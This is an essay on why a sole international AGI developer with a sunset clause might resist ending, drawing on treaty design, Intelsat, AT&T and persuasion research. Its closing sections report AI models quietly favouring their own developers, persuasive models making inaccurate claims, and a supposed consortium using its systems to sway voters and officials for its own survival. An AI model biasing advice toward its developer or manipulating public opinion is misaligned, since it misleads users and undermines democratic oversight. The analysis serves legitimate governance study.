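# Why an exclusive AGI developer could be harder to end than past monopolies

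## The proposed consortium and its promise to end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Several researchers have proposed giving the sole right to develop it to a single international consortium run by a group of governments. The consortium would train frontier models, the most capable models of their day, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. Ending this exclusive right means lifting the ban, though the consortium could continue as one developer among several. Some of the proposals promise in advance to end the exclusive right, and a founding rule that contains this promise is called a sunset clause.

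As of December 2026, no such consortium exists, and competing companies develop frontier AI. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capability index. Google was not far behind. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's newest Gemini model put the company closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

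Governments have so far pursued looser forms of cooperation. In July 2026, 29 states agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a forum for cooperation and governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Neither plan includes a joint developer. That idea goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, which were American proposals for an international monopoly over atomic energy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still lists an AI version of those plans among the options for governing superintelligence.

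### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest form of the monopoly. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs and would check one another's compliance. Later they would also track the specialised chips needed to train AI and restrict their export to states outside the treaty.

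The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a figure chosen with the models of 2023 in mind. A FLOP, or floating point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total over a training run measures how much computing went into a model. Epoch AI gives about 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit, for the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, which produced Grok 4. A ban at a fixed threshold therefore covers more projects every year, as ordinary projects come to use more computing. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warned that regulators who rely on such thresholds must either raise them over time or cope with a large number of models. MAGIC would instead lower its threshold, since better algorithms let smaller runs produce equally capable systems. Whether the threshold stays fixed or falls, the monopoly that members would eventually have to end could be much broader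 than the one they agreed to.

Inside the facility, safety would come before speed. Researchers would first build provably safe models that match existing ones, then extend them slowly and stop whenever they lacked proof of safety. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, face prison for leaks, and accept a ban on similar work after they left. Member countries would share the benefits.

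The paper proposes no end date, review or procedure for dissolving the consortium. It speaks only of laying the groundwork for "long-term, safe regulation". This may be a matter of scope, since Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave the legislative details and the politics to others, and it would be unfair to read the omission as a plea for permanence. But under the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke (2026) cites in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a treaty with no provision for its own termination generally ends only if all parties consent. A single party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. There is a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. A MAGIC treaty with the same omission would thus give each member a veto over ending it.

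### The draft treaty of January 2026

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan, including a plain-English treaty for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", after the 1960s satellite consortium. MacAskill favours an international project only tentatively. He described the text as work in progress on a line of research he did not plan to continue, and expected many specifics to be wrong. The draft is still useful here because it sets a date for the promised end.

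The consortium's stated purpose is to build AGI that is safe, secure and beneficial. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states and large companies could buy in later. The consortium would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the models and would own the results.

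Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only with the organisation's approval and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. That threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's limit and about twice the Grok 4 figure. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run of this size needs at least 200,000 AI graphics chips. Epoch AI reports growth of roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a doubling takes about five months, so such a run is not a remote prospect. On paper the rule is softer than MAGIC's because it allows exceptions, but the organisation would grant those exceptions and could move the threshold, so it would decide how much competition it faced.

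The draft is, by its own terms, an interim arrangement. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The deadline would be 2035 if AGI arrived in 2030, and 2045 if it arrived in 2042 or never.

The deadline depends largely on who decides that AGI has arrived. The draft defines AGI as a system that does essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and it leaves doubtful cases to a committee of experts. An earlier report by MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), required performance equal to the most capable humans on cognitive tasks and did not mention cost. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg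 Brockman, president of OpenAI, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. It notes that neither offered a test and that no generally accepted one exists. Yet when Hong gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work two months later, none met the standard the group sets for its employees. If the treaty had been in force, a committee that agreed with Nvidia and OpenAI would have set the deadline at 2031, while a sceptical one could have left it at 2045.

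### Why a monopoly, and why only for a time

MacAskill's main argument for a monopoly is that it would give the developer time to check whether its systems are safe. He takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities leap ahead within months or a few years. A developer with close rivals can hardly pause during such a period, but a monopolist can, and he thinks even a few months' pause could be very valuable. A monopolist could also favour peaceful applications over military ones, rule out especially dangerous uses, and more easily guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with enough computing power to run it. The drawbacks Forethought identifies are slower innovation, more bureaucracy and, above all, the concentration of power.

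That last worry is the reason for the time limit, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) explains it. Whoever builds AGI must decide whose instructions and which principles it follows, and the obvious final authority is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion then puts the project far ahead of everyone else, the board controls something close to a world government. It might hand power back, for instance by releasing the models, but that would be its choice. MacAskill and Hadshar call this scenario speculative and name other outcomes, including one in which progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. They prefer a consortium but concede that outsiders would find it harder to check than a single country, since it would command more military force, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries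 outside.

They argue that nobody yet knows how to design a government for a world with AGI. People will do better after more thought and with help from the AI itself, so they think the first arrangement should expire and leave the question open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) extends this advice to any major new law or institution, citing as a precedent Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. An expiry date also lets founders sign sooner, because they can leave their disagreements for the renegotiation. Intelsat's other partners accepted American dominance at the start because everyone expected it to decline. The Forethought report on Intelsat grants that this bargain may not carry over to AI, because a leading country that expected its advantage to grow would have less reason to offer it.

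The time limit is most valuable if the consortium becomes extremely powerful, which is also when the consortium could most easily ignore it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the promiser will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

### A date, a condition or a vote

A sunset clause can end the exclusive right on a fixed date, when a condition is met, or if members don't vote to renew it. Founders can combine these options. The closest study of this choice is Finke's paper on treaties that cap the computing power used in AI training. Those treaties don't involve a joint developer, but most of the considerations also apply to a consortium.

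A fixed date is the easiest ending condition to verify, but it arrives whether or not the danger has passed. Finke adds that companies confident of the ending would use the remaining time to prepare a rush, and that everyone with a stake in the decision could concentrate their lobbying around a known date. MacAskill has suggested that a law could also expire after a certain amount of computation, which would bring the review forward if AI sped up events.

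Ending the consortium when a condition is met, such as proof that advanced AI is safe to develop, fits the purpose better but is much harder to apply. Members could appoint a council of experts to judge the risk, but governments may weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the council, or simply be more or less cautious. They could instead name specific technical problems and wait for solutions, which is clearer but may miss the real danger. Developers would try to satisfy the wording of the condition, whatever its intent, and those who profit from the restrictions might try to keep them after they were no longer needed. Finke examined a series of arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. The paper recommends a mixture, in which a new organisation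 spends a fixed period working out the conditions and members may withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

With a renewal vote, the members judge the situation when the time comes, so it matters what happens if they deadlock. A deadlock ends the monopoly if the exclusive right expires unless a majority renews it, but the monopoly continues if the right lasts until a majority abolishes it.

The 2026 draft combines a date with a condition and then calls for a successor agreement, which raises the problem of deadlock in another form. If the members cannot agree on a successor by 2045, the old arrangement may lapse, or it may continue until they do. If it continues, any member content with the interim terms can keep them by rejecting every alternative, and the deadline becomes little more than a date for negotiations. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global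 Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the founding text of Intelsat, provided that it would stay in effect until its successor entered into force.

If the arrangement is set to lapse, those who want to keep any part of it have to make concessions before the deadline. If they fail to reach an agreement, the ban would disappear overnight, and the race that the founders wanted to prevent could start again with far more capable systems. A lapse would also leave open who gets the models, which belong to the organisation under the draft. MacAskill's text provides for neither outcome, and a supermajority of the organisation's members could amend the treaty, including its deadline.

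### What an ending on time requires

Even a well-drafted clause for ending the monopoly depends on four things outside the text: members who want the monopoly to end, knowledge of whether the conditions for ending it are met, the power to enforce the ending, and a substitute for the monopoly. The following sections review how earlier exclusive institutions fared, then discuss each of these requirements.

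Members would still have to want to end the consortium at the deadline, perhaps twenty years after signing and under different governments. By then they may have got used to the income. Under the 2026 draft, members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, and even non-members who respect the ban would get a share, so few states would lack a financial reason to continue.

Knowledge matters most when the clause ending the consortium depends on a condition. Someone has to establish that AGI exists, or that it is safe for others to build, and the best evidence would be in the consortium's own laboratories. A fixed end date removes much of this difficulty, though members deciding what should come next still need to know what the consortium's systems can do.

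Ending the consortium also takes power, because a treaty's expiry does not by itself move model weights or switch off a data centre. Somebody must be able to do that against resistance, which depends partly on where the hardware is. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, so other members would be trying to enforce an ending largely on US soil. MacAskill's proposal includes technical safeguards against this, such as shutdown switches for the leaders of every founding member. The draft treaty does not contain these safeguards. It only places half of the organisation's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries.

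Lifting the ban would not immediately create a substitute that could take over the consortium's work. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre would take twelve. A newcomer would also need staff, data and a competitive model. Until a substitute was ready, governments and firms that relied on the consortium's systems would have to keep using them or do without.

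## What ended or preserved earlier exclusive institutions

Public institutions end more often than people tend to think, although large international organisations seldom do. The main counts cover government agencies and international organisations in general, not just monopolies, so they give only a rough baseline for an exclusive AGI developer. They also give little evidence about who or what causes institutions to end. The histories of two monopolies, Intelsat and AT&T, give more. Intelsat is the model for the 2026 draft treaty, and AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until an antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984.

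### How often institutions end

The best-known evidence that government agencies last comes from a 1976 study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. He checked which of the 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, and found that 27, or about 15%, had disappeared. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) compares the same 27 with a total of 421, which appears to include agencies founded after 1923 and makes the losses look even smaller.

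Lewis's main objection is that Kaufman's sample missed many short-lived agencies. An agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950, for example, existed in neither of Kaufman's two years. Kaufman also looked only inside the executive departments, where agencies may be better protected. Lewis instead listed the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis's paper gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

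That figure depends on a fairly generous definition of an ending. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In the second case, the staff and some of the work continued elsewhere. In 1995, Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. The same year, it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. It had similarly divided the Atomic Energy Commission's work between two successors in the 1970s. An exclusive right could also pass to a successor in this way, even when the original agency is counted as terminated.

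The Federal Energy Administration shows that an agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. The US government set it up in rudimentary form in late 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, to regulate oil and gas and promote conservation for a couple of years. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) complained that the agency had since adopted energy independence as its new purpose and looked permanent. In 1977 Congress folded it into the new Department of Energy, which continued its work.

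Lewis also estimated what affects an agency's hazard rate, meaning the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president at the agency's founding. It more than tripled when one party controlled both Congress and the White House at the founding and the other party later controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Lewis's coefficient for agencies designed to be temporary implies a hazard rate about 3.7 times as high as for other agencies.

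This last figure is mildly encouraging for sunset clauses, but temporary agencies usually have a task that runs out. Lewis's example is the Resolution Trust Corporation, which disposed of the assets of failed savings banks and then had little left to do. It is hard to tell whether such agencies close because their founders planned it or because nobody needs them any more.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that over an agency's first fifty years, the risk of termination peaks about five years after it starts, and that high deficits and divided government lower that risk. If treaty bodies followed the same pattern, a deadline twenty years after founding would come long after the risk had peaked.

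*The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) uses a dataset of 534 international organisations going back to 1815. An organisation counts as dead if it no longer has three member states, has held no plenary meeting for ten years or has lost its secretariat, unless it continued under another name or inside another organisation. By this test, 140 (26%) had died. An earlier count cited in the paper puts the share at 39%, largely because it includes many organisations that merged or were replaced by a successor. Only four of the 218 endings in the earlier count occurred because a founding treaty expired, as the European Coal and Steel Community's did in 2002. Few founders set an expiry date, so there is very little experience with such dates, and the small number is not evidence that they fail.

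Large organisations are much more durable. Dijkstra and Debre call an organisation major if at least half of all states ever belonged to it, it had strong powers such as a court or binding arbitration, or it had at least fifty staff. In the dataset, 10% of major organisations had died, against 33% of minor ones. Among the 49 with at least 300 staff, only one had died. Probably only a small part of this gap arises because surviving organisations have more time to grow, since very few that begin with fewer than fifty staff ever pass that number.

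Dijkstra and Debre attribute the durability partly to the members and partly to the staff. Member states would rather find a new use for an organisation than write off what they have invested in it, as they did with NATO after the Cold War. They also tolerate poor performance because negotiating a replacement is difficult and uncertain. Staff look for new tasks or fight closure with the help of friendly governments.

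The International Refugee Organization is the most instructive exception, because its founders meant it to be temporary and it did close. They set it up in 1946 to help refugees and displaced people in Europe. It had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and spent around $400 million in under five years. The United States paid more than half of that and wanted to stop paying. The staff had fallen to 677 by the end of 1951, and the organisation closed in 1952. Its main assets were refugee camps in Western Europe, which had little other use, and its staff made no serious effort to keep it open. However, the work expanded again under the UN High Commissioner for Refugees. Members had created that body with a much narrower role, but it soon expanded its mandate because refugees elsewhere still needed help.

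### Intelsat and the promise to renegotiate

Intelsat's founders agreed in 1964 to build a single global satellite system and ruled out regional systems while the interim agreement lasted. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system. The annex to the agreement gives 61.0% to COMSAT, the company that represented the United States and managed the system, although Forethought puts the share at 60.1%. New members could reduce COMSAT's share only to about 50.6%, because the agreement limited their combined share to 17%. On the most important questions, the United States needed the support of partners with a further 12.5% of the votes, but the other members could not outvote it.

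Intelsat's other founders accepted an American majority in return for a promise to negotiate definitive arrangements later. Under the text published in the UK Treaty Series, Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the options by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the members would try to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970. There was no penalty for missing that date. Because the interim agreement ran until its successor took effect, a breakdown in the talks would have left the American majority in place indefinitely. The treaty also listed making the interim arrangements permanent as an option for the committee to consider.

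The talks succeeded, but slowly. The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference met in February 1969. A preparatory committee spent the rest of that year narrowing the rival proposals. At a second conference in early 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft. Delegates agreed on the final text in May 1971, and the agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. In the meantime, the United States kept its majority, although its share fell as new members joined.

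The United States gave up that position even though the text allowed it to wait. According to Forethought, the United States, whose lead was expected to shrink anyway, had traded later influence for speed and early control, and its negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. This explains why the Americans made the promise better than why they kept it. The other members could apply some pressure. Any of them could leave on three months' notice, and a global system needed ground stations on foreign soil and radio frequencies that countries allotted internationally, with one vote each. The United States also wanted Intelsat to be a diplomatic success against the Soviet Union, which an open breach with its allies would have spoiled. It is difficult to say how much each of these mattered in the negotiations.

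The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), ended the American voting majority. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their voting weight. The United States could still block the first route on its own, but not the second. COMSAT was to hand over management to an international executive within six years.

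None of this ended Intelsat's monopoly, and the founders had never promised that it would. In 1964 members promised a new division of control, which they later delivered. But the 1964 agreement also required the definitive arrangements to respect its original principles, including a single global system, and the 1971 preamble repeated that aim. A less prominent change in the new treaty weakened the exclusivity: members could set up separate satellite systems after a consultation procedure, and the findings of Intelsat's assembly on those plans were only recommendations.

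Competitors arrived over the next two decades. The Soviet Union launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Domestic satellite systems began to take business in the 1970s, and regional ones, such as Europe's Eutelsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s Intelsat lost telephone traffic between fixed points to fibre-optic cable. Washington had foreseen this kind of threat from the beginning, and in the 1960s it pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new cables wherever both were practicable, since more cable capacity might have made the satellite system unprofitable. This pressure could protect Intelsat from cable only in its early years.

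Competition also turned the richer members against Intelsat. It forced Intelsat to cut prices in developed countries. Because Intelsat's rules required equal rates for everyone, it had to charge the same low prices in poorer countries, where it had little competition and could have charged far more. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to subsidise other countries in return for goodwill. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, 37 years after the interim agreement and 28 years after the definitive one took effect.

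Whether this ended Intelsat depends partly on the definition. Dijkstra and Debre list it among the major organisations that died, but in a footnote they also list it among those that continued in another form. A treaty organisation with fewer than a dozen staff still oversees the private company. The amended treaty, as published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2009), binds the company by contract to core principles and requires it to keep certain customers connected. The members gave up ownership and control of the satellites but separately protected users who might have had no alternative.

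### AT&T and the break-up of 1984

AT&T could have gained a monopoly in satellite communications. In the 1950s and 1960s, according to Forethought, it owned most domestic telephone service in the United States and almost all international telephone service originating there, and it did some of the most important early research on communications satellites. In the summer of 1960, it told the Federal Communications Commission, the industry's regulator, that it planned to build a global system. The government created COMSAT instead, in part because it did not want another AT&T monopoly. The established carriers received half of COMSAT's shares and six of the fifteen seats on its board.

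AT&T's telephone monopoly on the ground was much harder to end. The company combined local and long-distance service with its own equipment maker, Western Electric, and with Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented in 1947. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to make AT&T give up Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on the company for military work, pressed for leniency, which helped AT&T stay intact under a 1956 settlement. In return, AT&T agreed to stay out of unregulated businesses such as computing and to license its patents to others, most existing ones royalty-free.

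By the time of the next lawsuit, the technology had changed. Microwave radio could carry long-distance calls from tower to tower, so a newcomer on a busy route no longer had to lay a cable alongside AT&T's. A small company called MCI applied in 1963 to serve businesses between Chicago and St Louis, and the FCC approved the plan in 1969. Two years later, the FCC opened similar services to other firms. When MCI went on to offer ordinary long-distance calls, the FCC tried to stop it, but a federal appeals court sided with MCI in 1977. MCI still needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers, and AT&T's treatment of competitors that asked for such connections became a central issue in the government's case.

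AT&T also claimed that only it could judge what was safe for the network. For years it had barred customers from attaching equipment made by anyone else, saying it might damage the network. After the FCC struck down that ban in its 1968 Carterfone decision, AT&T insisted that customers use protective devices it supplied. The National Academy of Sciences studied the question for the FCC and concluded in 1970 that uncontrolled connections could do harm, but that technical standards and certification could prevent it. The FCC later adopted a registration scheme along those lines. AT&T's warning had some substance, but outside engineers could examine it and find a remedy that did not require a monopoly.

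AT&T also fought back in Congress, where its allies introduced a bill in 1976 to protect its long-distance monopoly from new competitors. The bill attracted well over a hundred co-sponsors, but Congress never passed it. By then MCI, equipment makers and computer firms had their own reasons to lobby against it.

The Justice Department had filed a new suit in November 1974, and the trial opened in January 1981. The Defense Department again objected that national security depended on a unified network, but this time the Justice Department continued the case. In September 1981 the judge, Harold Greene, refused to dismiss it and indicated that the government's evidence pointed to serious violations. AT&T settled the following January, agreeing to give up its local telephone companies but keeping long-distance service, manufacturing and most of Bell Laboratories. The local companies became seven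 independent regional groups on 1 January 1984.

AT&T signed the settlement before there was a verdict, and in return the new terms freed it to enter the computer business. A court therefore did not simply force the company to give up its monopoly, but AT&T would hardly have agreed without a real prospect of losing the case.

The country's dependence on the telephone network did not prevent the break-up, because the network could keep running under several owners. The regional companies took over the local exchanges and their staff. To meet the military's concern, the settlement required the companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Most of the regional companies later merged into a few large groups, one of which now uses the AT&T name, but none regained the old monopoly over long-distance calls.

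### Which outside checks did the work

An outside check is anything the monopolist does not control that can force it to keep a promise or give up its monopoly. Rival technology was such a check on both AT&T and Intelsat. Without microwave radio, the government could have split up AT&T, but the long-distance piece would have remained a monopoly. Without regional satellites and fibre-optic cable, Intelsat's members would have had much less reason to sell. Both monopolies covered only the supply of a service, so others could still develop the technology behind it, whereas the AGI consortium's members would ban rival development.

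Rivals could use their technology only because someone with authority over the market let them in. The FCC and the appeals court did this for MCI. Intelsat's own members did it for satellites in 1971, when they loosened the rule against separate systems. No court had authority over Intelsat as American courts had over AT&T, so the pressure had to come from the members.

The antitrust cases against AT&T in 1949 and 1974 offer a rough comparison of what a court can do with and without other checks. Both cases relied mainly on the same law, and the Defense Department opposed both. By the second case, however, competitors had shown that they could provide long-distance service, and they could testify about how AT&T had treated them. That is good reason to think that competition strengthened the government's case, although the officials and the judge had changed too, and another Justice Department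 might have dropped the suit.

Independent expertise also helped by letting regulators test AT&T's claims about its own network. Intelsat's founders provided for independent expertise from the start. Signatories had the right to use inventions and technical data from the organisation's contracts without royalties, though only for the Intelsat system. When bids were comparable, the managers were to spread the work among member countries. These rules plausibly helped other countries build the skills they later used in their own systems, but this has not been proven.

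The remaining checks are money and the freedom to leave. The United States could wind down the refugee organisation because it paid most of the bills. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, the risk that an organisation will end rises with the share of its members that withdraw. The departure of a dominant regional power is instead associated with the organisation's survival, and many such powers return, often after reforms. A single powerful member that leaves may therefore change an organisation without ending it.

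Intelsat and AT&T can illustrate how outside checks work, but two cases cannot establish how often they succeed, especially when both were chosen because the monopoly ended. A fair estimate would need a sample of exclusive institutions that includes those that kept their position despite rivals, courts and dissatisfied members. The survival studies do not provide one, because they track whether an organisation still exists, not whether it is still exclusive. Intelsat, for example, lost its near-monopoly years before it would have stopped being counted as a surviving organisation.

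The checks were slow even where they worked. AT&T was broken up 35 years after the Justice Department sued it in 1949. The 1974 lawsuit alone took more than nine years from filing to separation, even though AT&T was subject to American law throughout and outsiders understood its technology.

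## Persuading the public and lobbying governments with its own systems

The exclusive right will end only if enough member governments still want to end it when the deadline comes, and the consortium would have good reason to change their minds. Its AI systems could hold conversations, write arguments and draft laws at very low cost. AT&T had no such tool when its allies in Congress tried to protect its monopoly. The consortium could use these systems to persuade voters, who choose most members' governments, or to lobby ministers, legislators and officials.

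Researchers have measured in some detail how AI changes the opinions of ordinary people. There is less evidence about lobbying, and it comes mainly from older theories of how interest groups gain influence and from what AI companies now spend on politics.

### What a conversation with an AI can change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The journal Science published it in December 2025, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. They moved opinion by about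 9.4 points in the average condition, compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

A conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. A system that combined every advantage tested would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

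*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than the canvassers and 8.2 points more than the random workers.

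For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The gap between the AI and the debaters, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The researchers then slowed the AI to human speed and length, so that it wrote about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of almost 300 at once. The slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Most of AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver, which does not require the world's most advanced model.

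That explanation may not fit every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that instructions to argue from information helped Claude and Grok models but made GPT models less persuasive. The paper also compared AI with the advertisements that campaigns already use. One comparison measured support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. A conversation with a model raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. A conversation takes far more of a person's time than a video, so a larger effect per person reached need not mean a larger effect per minute or per dollar.

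Opinions matter to the consortium only if they lead to political pressure. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. There were eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, and a signature counted only if the participant submitted a name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

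The models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst of eight for getting them to sign. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, although with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Signing rose mostly among people who already supported the cause, while attitudes shifted mostly among those who did not. Before a vote on renewal, a consortium might therefore find it easier to get its supporters to write to their governments than to convert its critics.

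### From single conversations to an electorate

Suppose one adult in ten in a member country has such a conversation about the consortium, each of them moves 13 points in its favour, and nobody else changes their mind. The average shift across the public is then 1.3 points. These are points on an agreement scale, not a share of the vote, because someone who moves from 20 to 33 still disagrees, while someone who moves from 45 to 58 has changed sides.

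The average can also hide how many people switch sides. In the experiments with expert persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for ended up supporting it. If half the public opposed renewal and a tenth of those opponents had the conversation, about 2.4% of the public would switch sides at that rate. That could decide a close referendum, though some of them might have changed their answer anyway when asked again.

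Most of the effect fades, with between 36% and 42% of it remaining after a month in the 2025 study. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the expert experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. At that rate, the 1.3-point shift in the example would shrink to about 0.2 points by the following year. A single campaign long before the deadline would achieve little, but one in the final weeks could still have most of its effect when members decided. If the end date were fixed, the consortium would know when to campaign. Similarly, Finke warned that a fixed date would concentrate ordinary lobbying. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

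Reaching a tenth of the public is also a generous assumption. The researchers paid their participants, and unpaid people may not spend ten minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods are currently easier to scale up. A consortium might find it easier to scale up chatbot persuasion than a political campaign would, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week and some of them ask about politics. If the consortium's models answered a large share of those questions, it could reach those users without paying for their attention.

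People might discount what those models told them about the consortium. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model was biased against their political party. The stronger version of the warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28%, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Participants who had read it wrote more and argued back more. Critics of a consortium arguing for its own survival would point out its obvious self-interest. Yet nearly three quarters of the effect remained after the warning, and a warning only helps people who notice that the conversation has turned to the consortium.

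### Models that favour their developer

The consortium might not need an organised campaign if its models tended to describe it favourably. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies for this tendency. The models read 206 news stories that were unflattering to one of the companies and answered questions such as whether the story was accurate and how it reflected on the company. Other models then scored how favourable the answers were.

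Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient towards their own developer than towards others, after allowing for each model's general leniency and how bad each story was. They found no evidence of this for Google, Meta or Alibaba. A score of 1 on their measure would mean that a model always defended its own developer and always condemned the others. The scores ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. For all four developers whose models showed a bias, the newest model showed the least. This could reflect real improvement or chance, or the newer models may have been better at recognising that they were being tested.

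Some AI models also favour their developers when giving ordinary advice. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and usually did not tell the user that the company had influenced its answer. OpenAI's models showed no such bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another test, coding agents graded texts labelled with different models' names, although a single model had written them all. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to texts labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of texts. Many of the biases in the study were small, and the researchers had developed most of the tests on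 Claude models, so the results cannot be used to rank the companies.

Neither study shows that a developer intended the bias, and neither measured whether it changed users' opinions of the company. For the consortium, intention might make little practical difference. Training on the developer's documents could give a model a mild bias toward the developer, which would then affect its answers in every member country.

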